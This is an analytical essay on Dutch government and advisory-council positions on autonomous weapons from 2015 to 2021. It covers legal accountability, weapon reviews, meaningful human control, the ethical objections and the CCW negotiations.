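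In the last case, people program and deploy a weapon lawfully, but it attacks civilians because a component fails or someone has hacked it. In 2015, AIV and CAVV saw no fundamental difference between this and similar failures of other weapons, though they expected the risk to grow as systems became more complex and more closely linked. A commander who accepted a significant risk of failure would be reckless. They did not say who would be liable if the commander had no reason to expect the failure.

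In 2021 the AIV and CAVV concluded that it is "quite possible that nobody can be held legally liable" when everyone has done their own job properly. Neither the operator nor the commander is criminally liable for an unforeseeable malfunction, and the councils called it morally indefensible to convict an operator in such a case. Commanders may still face disciplinary measures under military law. Developers are difficult to hold liable because they work so far from the battlefield, and Boutin thinks that prosecuting them for anything but intentional wrongdoing would probably be scapegoating. The councils added that the state may still be responsible. Their conclusion about individuals is close to what Human Rights Watch had argued six years earlier.

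Whether this is a gap in the law depends on what one compares the weapon with. If an ordinary missile's guidance fails and it hits a house, there may be no criminal, and few people would call that a gap. But if a soldier shoots the people in the house, a court can try him. Human Rights Watch compares fully autonomous weapons in some respects with soldiers, so it is concerned with acts that would be crimes if a person committed them intentionally. For a weapon like Harpy, the comparison with a missile seems better, because people choose the type of target and the area. Still, as armed forces move more choices from soldiers to machines, more wrongful deaths will look like accidents, even if the law treats each accident correctly.

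In 2016, the party D66 asked the ministers about war crimes that result from technical faults or programming errors. The ministers answered that existing law is sufficient as long as there is meaningful human control, and that realistic tests must ensure such control, according to the Tweede Kamer. Tests can make faults rarer, but the ministers did not really address who is responsible for war crimes that result from the remaining faults.

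### The responsibility of states

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty, because the law does not require proof that the state intended the harm. AIV and CAVV said in 2015 that states must buy autonomous weapons from reliable producers, test them, and train commanders to anticipate their effects. A state that neglects these duties breaks international law, and Boutin points out that this can happen before the state has deployed the weapon or harmed anyone.

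Boutin also points out that states act only through people, so to hold a state responsible for an attack, a court must be able to treat it as the conduct of someone acting for the state. This may be disputed if the operator had too little control over the weapon for the attack to count as their conduct. But she thinks existing rules arguably cover weapons that people supervise.

In 2021, AIV and CAVV listed several advantages of state responsibility. States have more money than individuals to compensate victims, and the threat of liability may make them more careful at every stage, from design to use. Victims can sometimes sue a state in its own courts, as in the Srebrenica case against the Netherlands. But in 2015 the councils had warned that victims often struggle to find a court with jurisdiction, overcome a state's immunity and enforce a judgment.

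The councils' main addition in 2021 was *strict* state responsibility, under which a state is responsible for damage even if it took every precaution and broke no rule. Some treaties on space activities already work this way. Suppose the munition over the coast malfunctions and kills two technicians at a harbour radar. Under strict responsibility, their families would need to show only that the weapon had caused the deaths, whereas ordinary rules would require them to show that the state had violated an obligation, for example by testing the software badly.

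AIV and CAVV made an exception for lawful attacks on military targets. If a munition correctly attacked a military radar and killed two technicians nearby, the state would owe their families nothing as long as the deaths were not excessive in relation to the military advantage. The families would therefore still have to find out whether the weapon had failed or worked as intended, and the state would hold most of the evidence. A strict regime would probably need to require the state to release the weapon's recorded data, or presume a malfunction until the state shows otherwise.

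States would also have to conclude a new treaty, which Boutin expects to be difficult. She would rather they enforce existing law first. The councils were more enthusiastic and called strict responsibility "ideally suited" to autonomous weapons, but did not include it in any of their ten recommendations. Strict responsibility could compensate the families and give the state a reason to buy better weapons, but nobody would stand trial, so part of the original complaint would remain. Human Rights Watch had already rejected compensation without proof of fault as a substitute for accountability, because victims are also entitled to see the guilty punished.

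### What a weapon review can check

Because the law depends so heavily on what people know before launch, AIV and CAVV recommended strengthening the article 36 review of autonomous weapons by using meaningful human control as a benchmark. Reviewers would check whether the design gives people enough control to guarantee compliance with the law. In the Netherlands, this is a task for the defence ministry's review committee, the Advisory Committee on International Law and the Use of Conventional Weapons.

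Meaningful control is hard for the committee to assess because it examines a weapon before anyone uses it, and the councils say much of the control lies in how a commander uses the weapon. The ministers nevertheless told parliament that reviewers must look specifically at whether people would still have meaningful control in the wider loop.

The Dutch procedure has a partial solution. According to the ministers' answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the committee can approve a weapon "onder voorwaarden" (under conditions), with specific rules for its use. It might, for example, approve a loitering munition only for use over open sea and for at most two hours. The review would then cover some of the choices the commander would later make.

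### The precedent of landmines and cluster munitions

The Socialist Party asked whether landmines and cluster munitions, which many states have since banned, had once passed such reviews. The ministers confirmed that they had, according to the Tweede Kamer's records. They explained that these weapons were not yet illegal at the time, and that states later banned them mainly because some countries had often used them in ways that others considered unlawful. Reviewers assess whether a weapon can be used lawfully, so they will usually approve a simple firearm even though people can commit murder with one. Moral views may also change and lead to a new ban, which reviewers then apply.

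This is a reasonable account of what a review is for, but it also means that a favourable review proves little. It also fits poorly with the ministers' claim that states had banned mines for their effects. A careful reviewer should have noticed if mines were indiscriminate by nature. If the problem was how armies used them, reviews cannot prevent it, and it may arise again with autonomous weapons.

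Human Rights Watch draws the second conclusion from cluster munitions. Defenders of these weapons used to say that an army could lawfully fire them at a lone military target in an empty desert, but even generally responsible armed forces used them widely in populated areas. The argument for autonomous weapons on the high seas is similar. The best Dutch answer is to approve weapons under conditions, but this works only if commanders keep to the conditions when a war is going badly, and it does not bind other countries.

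In 2016, 174 states were parties to the protocol that requires weapon reviews, but the ministers admitted that they did not know which states carried them out, or how. They regarded reviews as a national responsibility and did not take up the Socialist Party's suggestion of making them international. Instead, Dutch diplomats had been asking states in the CCW for three years to be more open about their procedures.

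In 2021, AIV and CAVV went further and advised the government to call on states to write the duty to review weapons into their national law, as the Dutch member of parliament Salima Belhaj had also proposed. They suggested that these laws could also require states to publish their reviews. Other states could learn from the published reviews, and the public might trust the weapons more. The Netherlands already put its committee's advice on a government website, but the councils wanted it to be easier to find and in English. They also wanted the committee to coordinate talks between the government, companies and scientists.

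States will not publish weapon reviews in full, since doing so could show an enemy how to deceive the weapon. The conditions of an approval would be among the most useful parts to release. If the public knew that the committee had approved a munition only for the open sea, people could at least ask why it had been used to strike a harbour.

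## The government's adoption in 2016 and the dispute over control before launch

The cabinet accepted all eleven recommendations in the councils' first report. In their letter of 4 March 2016, Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert wrote that the advice supported existing policy and added to it. On some points they replied that the Ministry of Defence already did what the councils wanted. For example, it put a lot of work into testing new weapons and taught soldiers about the ethics of using force.

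### What the cabinet accepted and promised

The AIV and CAVV had offered their definition only "for the purpose of this report", but the ministers called it a working definition and made it the basis of Dutch policy. They wrote that the cabinet supported it "met inbegrip van" (including) the concept of meaningful human control. They therefore adopted a description of a weapon and a standard for its use in the same sentence, which may be one reason they later confused the two.

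The government also agreed that autonomous weapons could have a place in the Dutch forces, provided people kept meaningful control. GreenLeft took this as an implicit decision to acquire them. In May the ministers answered that the Netherlands had no weapon that met the definition and no current plans to acquire one.

The cabinet rejected fully autonomous weapons "op voorhand" (in advance), because nobody could use them in accordance with international law. The ministers described these as weapons without meaningful human control in the wider loop, whereas the councils had described them as weapons that learn and make their own rules. A weapon can fit the ministers' description without fitting the councils'. If a commander launched a Harpy without knowing anything about the area, he would have no meaningful control, so the ministers' wording would make Harpy fully autonomous. They can't have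 intended this, since they added that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist.

The cabinet rejected these weapons but did not support a moratorium on them, which it considered unfeasible. The ministers claimed that the Red Cross shared this opinion. They had to correct themselves in May, after the Dutch Red Cross told them that the ICRC had never commented on feasibility.

In the letter, the government promised that Dutch diplomats would propose the councils' interpretative guide in Geneva in April and keep pressing other states to review their weapons. The two ministries were already paying for doctoral research on meaningful human control, supervised at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam. The most concrete promise was that whenever the ministry acquired a weapon with autonomous functions, it would state explicitly that its review committee had checked the weapon against international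 law.

GreenLeft wanted a debate on the principle before any purchase. The ministers pointed instead to the normal procedure, in which parliament receives a letter about every strategic equipment project that costs more than €25 million or is politically sensitive. These letters would now mention the review, so members of parliament would learn that it had taken place, but the ministers had not promised to tell them what the committee thought about human control.

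### The ministers' argument

The peace organisation PAX criticised the councils' report in November 2015. In April 2016 it responded to the cabinet with a policy brief whose title means "Killer robots: the cabinet does not see the problem". On 22 April the foreign affairs committee of the Tweede Kamer sent the ministers questions from five parties, some of which came almost word for word from the brief. The Socialist Party, for instance, asked whether it was enough for people to influence the programming, the selection of targets and the moment of activation.

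The ministers' reply to that question, on 30 May, is the clearest statement of their argument. It has four premises:

1. People have programmed in advance the characteristics of the targets the weapon may attack.
2. People have weighed up the situation and decided to deploy the weapon.
3. People assess the result afterwards.
4. The use of the weapon complies with international law.

If all four hold, the ministers concluded, the selection of targets and the attack "in principe" (in principle) may be autonomous.

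The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that control before and after an attack can make up for a lack of control during it. Some of the critics' objections concern one of the premises, and others concern this assumption.

### Who limits the criteria?

PAX asked how broad the programmed limits could be. It asked whether a weapon might attack targets in one street, one city or a whole country, whether the criteria could cover everyone in uniform or all men over sixteen, and whether the weapon might search for an hour or a month. PAX thought it naive to expect people to program such weapons carefully enough to leave no room for doubt.

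The ministers set no upper limit on any of these. They relied on the commander to judge each situation and on the law to exclude the worst cases. The law does exclude some of them. Targeting "men over sixteen" would be unlawful because most of them are not fighters. Targeting "everyone in uniform" would also be unlawful, because that includes medics and wounded soldiers.

Criteria that are lawful on paper can still work badly. A weapon set to attack lorries towing guns might attack one towing a farm machine. The first premise remains true, because people set the criteria, but the criteria don't do what those people wanted. The outcome depends on whether someone found the problem in testing.

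PAX also complained that the councils and the cabinet trusted other states too much. They discussed how the Netherlands would use autonomous weapons and paid little attention to what would happen if many countries had them, or if the Netherlands were itself under attack. This objection makes their argument less useful as a proposal for an international rule, because any government can announce that its commanders weighed everything carefully before launch, and outsiders would find that hard to check. It does not refute the argument, which is about what a careful army may do.

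### What can change after launch

PAX objected mainly to the second premise, arguing that an attack may be lawful when the commander decides on it and unlawful by the time the weapon strikes. Its examples were an enemy tank moving into a populated area, civilians fleeing towards the target, and enemy troops surrendering when the weapon is already on its way.

The party D66 cited PAX's criticism that preset criteria can quickly become outdated, and added that military intelligence is sometimes incomplete or wrong. The Socialist Party asked about weapons that stay in the air for a long time and whose missions might need to be broken off.

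According to the ministers, a commander has to consider such changes before launch. He must weigh, among other things, whether there are enough safeguards to minimize the risk to civilians even if circumstances change quickly. If he thinks circumstances might change in a way that affects the mission, he does not use the weapon. The ministers thus agreed with PAX about the danger, but treated it as a limit on when people may use autonomous weapons rather than as a reason to reject them.

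This answer works better for some of PAX's examples than for others. The commander can keep the weapon from following the tank into the town by leaving the town out of the search area. Civilians are harder to predict. A road that is empty at noon may be full of refugees two hours later because of fighting elsewhere.

Surrender is the hardest case, because a commander cannot rule it out by choosing where to use the weapon. Soldiers can surrender in a desert, and a ship's crew can surrender on the high seas, where the councils thought autonomous weapons would generally be lawful. The weapon would itself have to recognise the surrender, as the SGR-A1 sentry gun is supposed to do when an intruder raises his arms. Otherwise the commander has to keep the search so short that a surrender is very unlikely, or use the weapon only against uncrewed targets such as incoming missiles. The ministers did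 not distinguish between weapons that attack people and those that attack objects, although the distinction seems to follow from their own answer.

GreenLeft members raised a different kind of change, asking whether weapons might continue an attack that the people responsible no longer supported. For example, two governments could agree on a ceasefire while a loitering munition still has three hours left to search. Nothing would have changed around the target, but nobody would want the attack any more. The ministers replied only that there is no gap in accountability as long as people have meaningful control in the wider loop. This does not answer the question, because the commander may be fully accountable for a launch that he now regrets and can't undo.

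### Assessing the attack afterwards

The third premise adds the least to the argument, because an assessment of one attack can improve only the next. A commander who knows he will have to account for his decision may also make it more carefully. In both cases, though, control is exercised through a decision made before a launch. Without the third premise, the ministers would be claiming only that a good decision before launch is enough.

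### Must people control the selection and attack?

The Socialist Party asked whether the ministers agreed with non-governmental organisations and scientists that people must have control at the moment of selection and attack. The ministers answered no, because some existing weapons already select and attack targets themselves. This is a weak reason, because a weapon can exist without being acceptable. Landmines and cluster munitions, for example, were in use before they were banned. The ministers' other reason was that a commander must weigh the decision carefully beforehand and be able to account for it afterwards, which repeats the premises.

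The same party asked whether the cabinet's view allowed a machine to make the decision to kill. The ministers replied that it did not allow handing over that decision "volledig" (entirely), so a machine could make part of it.

D66 referred to *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a 2016 paper by the International Human Rights Clinic and Human Rights Watch. In it, meaningful human control means control over the selection and engagement of targets, including when, where and how people use a weapon and against what or whom. A commander who launches a Harpy has some control over all of these, because he chooses the area, the period and the type of target.

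The two sides therefore disagree partly about how precise the human choice must be. With a guided missile, a person may choose a single vehicle at a known place. With the hypothetical munition over the enemy coast, the commander chooses a type of radar, which could be anywhere within 400 square kilometres, to be attacked at some time in the next four hours. In the argument about the wider loop, both sides tended to treat this as the difference between having control and not having it. But if the area were a hundred metres across and the search lasted a minute, few people would say that the commander had left the choice to the weapon.

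GreenLeft called for a ban on autonomous weapons and wanted people to be at least "on the loop", able to watch the weapon and intervene. The ministers repeated that control in the wider loop is sufficient. They did not raise the possible objections that an enemy may jam the radio link or that an operator may be too slow to stop an attack on an incoming missile.

The cabinet could have accepted GreenLeft's minimum without giving up any weapon the Dutch forces already had. Goalkeeper and Patriot have operators who can intervene, and the Netherlands had nothing like Harpy. The cabinet was keeping open the option of acquiring such weapons later, as PAX had suspected. But GreenLeft's minimum would not have guaranteed much by itself, because a person on the loop can still know too little to intervene sensibly.

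### Is the wider loop too broad?

Labour worried that the wider loop made the concept too broad by adding a fourth category to the usual three of in, on and out of the loop. PAX (2015) was blunter and headed its criticism "de loop als loophole". It argued that in most discussions the "loop" means the selection and attack of a target. The councils, it said, had stretched the term to cover the whole targeting process, which put human control so early that none was left over the critical functions.

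One test of this objection is what the Dutch standard excludes. People have decided when to use practically every weapon in history, so requiring only a person in the wider loop would exclude almost nothing. The councils also required the commander to know the weapon and be able to foresee what it might do.

The standard rules out careless uses of existing weapons, but hardly any type of weapon that existed in 2016. PAX wrote that readers of the report get the feeling that the problem has been defined away, because all existing weapons are found to be under control and the uncontrolled ones may never be built. This criticism seems fair about types of weapons but less fair about their use, where the standard can be quite strict if commanders take it seriously.

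Merel Ekelhof's research gives the councils some support. Ekelhof (2018) observed in *Autonomous weapons* that people who discuss meaningful human control usually look only at the weapon and its operator while the weapon is in use. They also assume that people have control over today's weapons. If that assumption is too optimistic, critics may be comparing autonomous weapons with an ideal that ordinary pilots don't meet either. This is a reason to look at the whole process, but it does not show that early control is enough.

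### The Red Cross's doubt

The International Committee of the Red Cross questioned the unstated assumption in *Autonomous weapons* (2016), a statement to the CCW meeting on 11 April. It agreed that people must keep control over weapons, but considered it "unclear" whether control during the development and deployment of an autonomous weapon can make up for little or no control while the weapon operates.

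PAX had told the cabinet that the ICRC advised keeping control over the critical functions. This went somewhat further than the ICRC's April statement, which left the matter open. The ministers described the ICRC's position more accurately in their answers to parliament, where they quoted its doubt and wrote that they had "begrip" (understanding) for it. They concluded that the use of highly autonomous weapons must have limits and is very risky in unpredictable or quickly changing situations.

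This is a sensible precaution, but it does not answer the ICRC's question of whether one kind of control can replace another. The ministers answered that people should be careful about when they rely on the replacement, which assumes that it sometimes works.

The ICRC's account of existing weapons may explain why it hesitated. Effective control over them seemed to it closely linked to their predictability and reliability and to strict limits on the task, targets, surroundings, area and time. People can arrange all of these before launch, and the councils had named nearly the same factors. But the ICRC also listed how far people can oversee the weapon while it operates and whether they can switch it off. People cannot switch off a weapon that meets the 2015 definition, and they may not be able to oversee it either. Experience with existing weapons therefore provides little evidence about whether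 the other limits would be enough alone.

Labour asked the ministers about three approaches that the ICRC had outlined in a separate paper. One was to develop parameters for human control and set specific limits on the autonomy of weapons. The ministers said they agreed with the ICRC and supported this approach, but they described it as working out the concept of meaningful human control in more depth and left out the specific limits.

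### Very few lawful uses and no exact boundary

The ministers conceded twice that the number of scenarios in which people could lawfully use an autonomous weapon was "zeer beperkt" (very limited). The councils had sounded more optimistic about lawful use at sea, in the air and in thinly populated areas.

Both times, the ministers linked this concession to the current state of technology. The restriction that reassured parliament in 2016 thus came mostly from the weapons' technical limits. As weapons become better at recognising targets, the number of lawful uses should grow, even if human control does not. If a new weapon could reliably detect civilians near a radar and break off its attack, commanders could lawfully use it in many more places, even though they would have no more control after launch than they have over a Harpy.

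The ministers also conceded that they could not give an exact boundary between meaningful control and its absence. The Socialist Party had asked where it lay and suggested that they could use an example. The ministers replied that every situation is different, and gave no example. In another answer, they added that the boundary also depends on technological developments.

Lawyers apply the rule of proportionality even though they cannot say exactly when harm to civilians becomes excessive, so a vague boundary is not a serious fault in itself. But they have a long practice of clear cases to work from, and meaningful human control had almost none. The cabinet also wanted to use the concept to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones, so it would have helped to describe at least one realistic use of an autonomous weapon that it considered unacceptable.

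### What counts as one attack?

GreenLeft asked whether the cabinet could imagine weapons that attack repeatedly without meaningful human control, and whether it would want weapons to fight out a war according to a preset process, with an evaluation at the end. The ministers rejected both ideas. They wrote that people must have meaningful control over every attack, and that several attacks by one weapon are essentially no different from several attacks by several weapons.

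Harpy does not raise this problem, because it destroys itself when it hits its target. But suppose a drone with six missiles searches the square off the enemy coast for four hours. It destroys a radar at ten o'clock and another at half past twelve, fifteen kilometres away. The commander launched the drone only once, so it is not obvious whether this was one attack or two.

If the launch and everything that follows form one attack, the ministers' requirement of control over every attack adds nothing. By the same reasoning, a drone with a hundred missiles and enough fuel for a month would carry out only one attack. Its campaign might well be unlawful, but the requirement would not rule it out.

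The requirement is stricter if every strike is a separate attack. The ministers' comparison suggests this reading, since six drones with one missile each would normally count as six attacks. But one officer could launch all six within a minute using the same criteria, so six attacks need not involve six separate decisions. The first strike can also change the situation for the second. After ten o'clock, the enemy may move its remaining radars into a village, and rescue workers may be on the coast road.

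The law gives limited help in deciding where one attack ends and the next begins. Article 49 of the First Additional Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, but does not set those boundaries. Article 51 forbids a bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as one, so a commander cannot make the whole town a single target. This rule does not cover a search over open sea.

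Article 36's 2013 test offers a middle course. Under this test, a new attack begins when someone would have to assess the target and its surroundings again. Two radars parked side by side would belong to one attack, while the radar that the drone finds two and a half hours later and fifteen kilometres away would probably belong to a new one.

This test creates a problem for the Dutch definition. If a person must make a new assessment before the second strike, the drone has to wait for permission. That person can then prevent the strike, so for the second attack the drone is no longer an autonomous weapon in the 2015 sense. The cabinet could avoid this only by saying that the assessment before launch covered every strike. That is plausible for a short search over an empty sea, but less so with each extra hour and missile. The statement about every attack makes most sense as a time limit that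 lets a weapon keep attacking only while the commander's original assessment holds. The ministers did not put it this way, but this reading would explain why they could not imagine autonomous weapons fighting a whole war.

### The objection from human dignity

Unlike the objections so far, the objection from human dignity would keep most of its force even if autonomous weapons made very few mistakes. In 2013 Christof Heyns asked whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill and when, even if they obey the law and cause fewer deaths than people would. He argued that if it is, no other consideration can justify it.

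AIV and CAVV discussed this argument in their chapter on ethics, along with Heyns's statement to the CCW meeting in April 2015. By then he had tied the argument to meaningful human control. He held that the law assumes a human decides whether to carry out a lawful attack, and that dignity is at stake when people no longer take part in decisions about life and death. He opposed weapons without meaningful control even if they could save lives. But he was open to the idea that someone who programs a weapon for a defined area and a limited time has already weighed necessity and proportionality, and so exercises a form of human control. He thought armed forces could and should use autonomous weapons in armed conflict as long as the weapons remained good tools in human hands.

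Heyns had thus moved much closer to the councils, but they went further and claimed that ethical issues cause no serious problems as long as people have meaningful control. They reasoned that people in the wider loop make a balanced decision to eliminate enemy units and objects, so the force is intentional even if the weapon selects the individual targets. They added that such weapons could help prevent civilian casualties.

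The councils also reported a dispute about whether machines would behave better than soldiers. The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks they could, because a robot feels no anger or desire for revenge and does not have to shoot in self-defence. He has proposed an "ethical governor", software that would stop a weapon from carrying out an order that violates humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch replied that machines also lack compassion. The law professor Rosa Brooks pointed out that humans planned the Holocaust and the Rwandan genocide. This dispute does not address Heyns's argument, since he was willing to assume that machines would do better.

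PAX stated its position in 2015 and repeated it in April 2016. It regards handing over the decision to kill as handing over morality. In its view, this harms the dignity of the people under attack, the soldiers, and those in whose name the soldiers fight. PAX would object even if the weapons could comply with humanitarian law, because it believes a decision about life and death must be a conscious choice and not the result of an algorithm.

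An obvious reply is that ordinary warfare is not very personal either. An artillery crew shelling enemy soldiers on a hill does not consider whether any particular soldier should die. If dignity requires considering this, then most shelling violates dignity, and the objection is to modern war in general.

The artillery crew, however, knows that there are people on the hill and decides to attack them. A commander who sends a weapon to look for soldiers in a valley until dusk may not know whether anyone is there. He chooses a description, and the weapon kills whoever matches it. It is hard to say whether this is worse for the victim, but it is further from the conscious choice that PAX asks for. PAX's position was also somewhat flexible, because it would accept a person having at least meaningful control over the final decision, so this disagreement, too, is about what control means.

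The councils said that control removes the serious ethical problems, but they defined control so that people can have it without choosing who is killed. This will not persuade someone who thinks dignity requires exactly that choice. The councils would have had to argue that choosing a type of target is enough, and their remark that the force is intentional only begins that argument.

The strength of the objection also depends on what the weapon attacks. It is weak against Goalkeeper shooting down a missile, and stronger against Harpy, because the radar Harpy attacks may have a crew. It is strongest against a sentry gun that fires at people.

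D66 thought it strange that the cabinet had said so little about ethics, and asked whether it is justifiable to kill people without the direct involvement of another person. Without quite answering yes, the ministers repeated the councils' claim, but added that "not problematic" does not mean "always good" and that armed forces should be very reluctant to use highly autonomous weapons. They also wanted the ethical debate to include self-driving cars, health care and banking. They did not respond to GreenLeft's question about whether a formal targeting process puts violence at such a distance that people pay less attention to ethics.

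### The Dutch position in Geneva, 2016 to 2020

At the CCW meeting of April 2016, Dutch diplomats proposed the interpretative guide and supported a formal group of governmental experts. Like most of the treaty's 121 members, the Netherlands wanted this group to discuss autonomous weapons without negotiating new restrictions. PAX (2016) urged the meeting to let the group start negotiating a new protocol in 2017. It disagreed with the Dutch definitions and the government's positive response to the report, but welcomed the discussion in the Netherlands and called on other states to hold one too.

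States set up the group in December 2016 but cancelled its first meeting, planned for August 2017, because of a shortage of money. In October Koenders sent parliament a letter, published for the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, naming three aims for the next meeting. The Netherlands wanted a working definition, so that states would stop misunderstanding each other. It also wanted further discussion of meaningful human control, and a unanimous conclusion that every weapon and its use must comply with international law. Koenders referred readers to the cabinet's response of March 2016 for the details of the Dutch position.

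*Keeping Control*, a survey for PAX by Kayser and Denk (2017), shows that the first aim was ambitious. Italy made almost the same distinction as the Netherlands but used different names. Italy called weapons that attack according to criteria set by people "highly automated", while the Netherlands called them autonomous. France reserved the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" for weapons under no human supervision, which could select targets independently of any preset criteria. Two governments could therefore hold similar views about Harpy while one defended autonomous weapons and the other said that none existed.

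Dutch officials did not always keep to their own definition either. Kayser and Denk report that the Netherlands cited Goalkeeper and Patriot as existing autonomous weapons that raise no legal or moral questions. This mistake made the Dutch case look easier than it was, because people can stop both systems and the critics worried most about weapons that people cannot stop.

For the meeting in November 2017, the Netherlands submitted its own working paper, which contained the definition, and a joint paper with Switzerland on weapon reviews. Both appear in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2017).

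By 2019 the emphasis had shifted from the definition to the targeting process. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Statement of the Netherlands* (2019), the diplomat Reint Vogelaar told the expert group on 26 April that this process enables people to make the assessments the law requires, and that existing law is therefore sufficient. He did not repeat the definition, but he described a stronger version of the promise about procurement. He said that when the Ministry of Defence informed parliament about a new weapon with autonomous functions, it explicitly mentioned the review's outcome on meaningful human control.

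States had still not agreed on a working definition. According to PAX's *Crunch Time* (2019), they also disagreed on whether they needed one before they could deal with the risks. Most thought it necessary to focus on the human role in the use of force, which was closer to the second Dutch aim.

Welsh (2019), the philosopher from whom the councils had taken the phrase "beyond the wider loop", wrote two partial drafts of a possible CCW protocol. The first represents what he takes campaigners to want, and requires a person between the selection of a target and the attack on it. The second, which he calls more cautious, follows the Dutch concept and accepts a person in the wider loop, where people define the classes of targets. Harpy would be illegal under the first draft but still allowed under the second.

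## The redrawn categories of 2021 and the call for a ban

In December 2021, AIV and CAVV called on states to ban "fully autonomous" weapons, although in 2015 they had advised against even a moratorium. They had changed the meaning of "fully autonomous" since 2015, and on some readings it now includes Harpy. It is therefore unclear whether Harpy would still be allowed under their ban, unlike under Welsh's two drafts.

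### The 2015 case against a moratorium

In 2015 AIV and CAVV concluded that the moratorium Heyns had called for would be neither useful nor workable.

The councils thought it unnecessary because commanders could use autonomous weapons lawfully as long as people made the decisions in the wider loop. They also wanted research to continue because they agreed with Max Louwerse, a Tilburg professor they had consulted, that nobody could keep track of the legal and ethical problems without understanding the technology.

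The technology also advances in small steps. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman had argued that this makes it hard to regulate, because it is difficult to say which step goes too far. Heyns, by contrast, feared that "technology creep" would bring the world to a dangerous point without anyone noticing, and wanted states to assess the situation early. The councils reported both views and preferred to watch developments for the time being.

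They gave four reasons to doubt that a moratorium was feasible. The first was that much of the technology is *dual-use*, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. A program that recognises lorries can count traffic or guide a missile, and it becomes part of a weapon only when someone combines it with the right hardware. Halting the development of such technology would therefore affect civilian companies too.

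This is a good argument against halting research, but a weaker one against halting use. Lasers are also dual-use, and a CCW protocol bans the use and transfer of those designed to blind people permanently, while surgeons and surveyors still use other lasers. The councils did not consider a moratorium that covered only use.

The councils also objected that states had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is, and asked "a moratorium on what?" That was a fair description of the talks in 2015, but the councils had just defined both autonomous and fully autonomous weapons, so they could have proposed an answer.

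Their third objection was that nobody could check whether states complied. Inspectors who enforce the nuclear non-proliferation treaty can look for uranium and plutonium, but an autonomous weapon may differ from an ordinary one only in its software. Inspectors would need access to both civilian and military companies, which few governments would accept, and without inspections no state could trust the others to comply.

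This seems to be the strongest objection, though it is not decisive. The convention against biological weapons has no inspectors, yet the councils noted that nobody had documented any use of such weapons since the ban. But armies may give up biological weapons more easily than autonomous ones, because biological weapons are much less useful to them.

Only five states spoke in favour of a moratorium or a ban at the CCW meeting of April 2015: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. The councils were right that a treaty needs wide support, but every government can use that reason to wait for the others.

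### The forecasts behind the advice

The advice also relied on forecasts. AIV and CAVV thought it unlikely that anyone would develop fully autonomous weapons, as defined in 2015, within the next few decades, and they could not see why a state would want them. They expected autonomous weapons to stay under meaningful human control for at least ten years.

These expectations depended on the councils' view that computers were increasingly good at navigating and at identifying objects and people, but far worse than humans at reasoning about context. The councils considered it "highly unlikely" that this would change in the short or medium term. Estimates of when machines would match human intelligence varied widely, but the average was several decades away.

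The councils also predicted that swarms of small, cheap autonomous systems would probably become operational within ten years. They expected autonomous weapons to play a limited part in most wars otherwise, because fighters increasingly operate among civilians and do not clearly distinguish themselves from them.

The forecast about human control supports the advice directly, since there is less reason to halt something that will remain under control. The other two forecasts are more ambiguous. If no state wants a fully autonomous weapon, a ban is not urgent, but states would also give up nothing they want by accepting it. The councils acknowledged that progress in artificial intelligence and robotics might force them to reconsider.

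### What had changed by December 2021

A new committee of eight wrote the second report. Three of its members, Bibi van Ginkel, Larissa van den Herik and Johan Lammers, had also worked on the first.

In 2021 AIV and CAVV gave the growth in investment and military activity as the main reason for their new position. They reported that the United States had spent €3.3 billion on semi-autonomous weapons in 2010 and would spend an estimated €14 billion on its whole drone programme by 2021. Russia wanted a third of its combat power to be semi-autonomous by 2030. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan used Israeli munitions that find and attack targets by themselves, including Harpy. According to the councils, Israel had also become the first country to use swarms of AI-controlled drones in combat, which it did in Gaza.

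Most of this evidence shows that drones had spread, not that people had lost control of them. The two American figures measure different things, and much of the money went to aircraft that people fly remotely. The councils wrote that existing systems could learn only to a limited degree. Their example was the Uran-9, a Russian robot tank that had struggled in Syria once it was far from its operators.

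The politics had changed more clearly. Thirty countries now supported a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, although they disagreed about whether it should also cover semi-autonomous ones. In 2019 the Dutch parliament had passed a motion by Sven Koopmans of the governing VVD that called for a binding international instrument on new potential weapons of mass destruction and condemned the development and use of autonomous weapons. In May 2021 Salima Belhaj of D66 proposed a treaty banning weapons outside human control. The councils sympathised with both initiatives but complained that neither clearly distinguished fully autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones.

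The councils still rejected a moratorium because the technology was still largely civilian, states had not agreed on which weapons to cover, and support remained too small. These objections also apply to the ban they recommended in the same report. A permanent ban needs a more precise definition than a temporary halt, and theirs would cover development as well as use. The councils could answer that their ban would only spell out what the law already requires, whereas a moratorium might stop lawful work, but this answer works only if the banned class is narrow and clear.

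### Two classes of weapon

The councils stopped using the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "beyond the loop" because these had not helped the international talks. They wrote that they still used the 2015 definition of an autonomous weapon. They changed the meaning of both "semi-autonomous" and "fully autonomous", although they wrote that they had left the other definitions intact.

A semi-autonomous weapon in the 2015 sense attacks a target that a person has selected. The 2021 sense covers any weapon with autonomous functions that leaves some degree of human control. This much larger class includes both the Reaper, a drone that people fly by remote control, and Goalkeeper, which can select its own targets.

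Under the councils' 2015 definition, a fully autonomous weapon acts on rules it has learned or made itself, and people are not even in the wider loop. In the 2021 summary, the councils first described it as a weapon that selects and engages specific targets "without human involvement".

In 2015 AIV and CAVV used almost this same sentence to describe *autonomous* weapons, but ended it with "in the narrow loop". In 2021 they dropped those four words and applied the rest to *fully* autonomous weapons. The omission matters because their argument in 2015 was that people could be absent from the narrow loop and still have control through the wider one.

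The councils said they still used the 2015 definition of an autonomous weapon, but it has little effect on the new categories. The definition requires that nobody can stop the attack. Goalkeeper and the Reaper do not meet that requirement, yet the councils now gave both as examples of semi-autonomous weapons, which they presented as one of the two kinds of autonomous weapon.

### The autonomy scale

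To take a broader view of autonomy, AIV and CAVV adopted the five levels that Amoroso and Tamburrini had developed from the work of roboticist Noel Sharkey. At level IV, a person can still abort the attack, while at level V nobody is involved once people have planned the mission and activated the weapon.

The councils classed levels I to IV as partial autonomy, with some form of meaningful human control. They wrote that weapons at level V are under no human control and are therefore fully autonomous and incompatible with humanitarian law.

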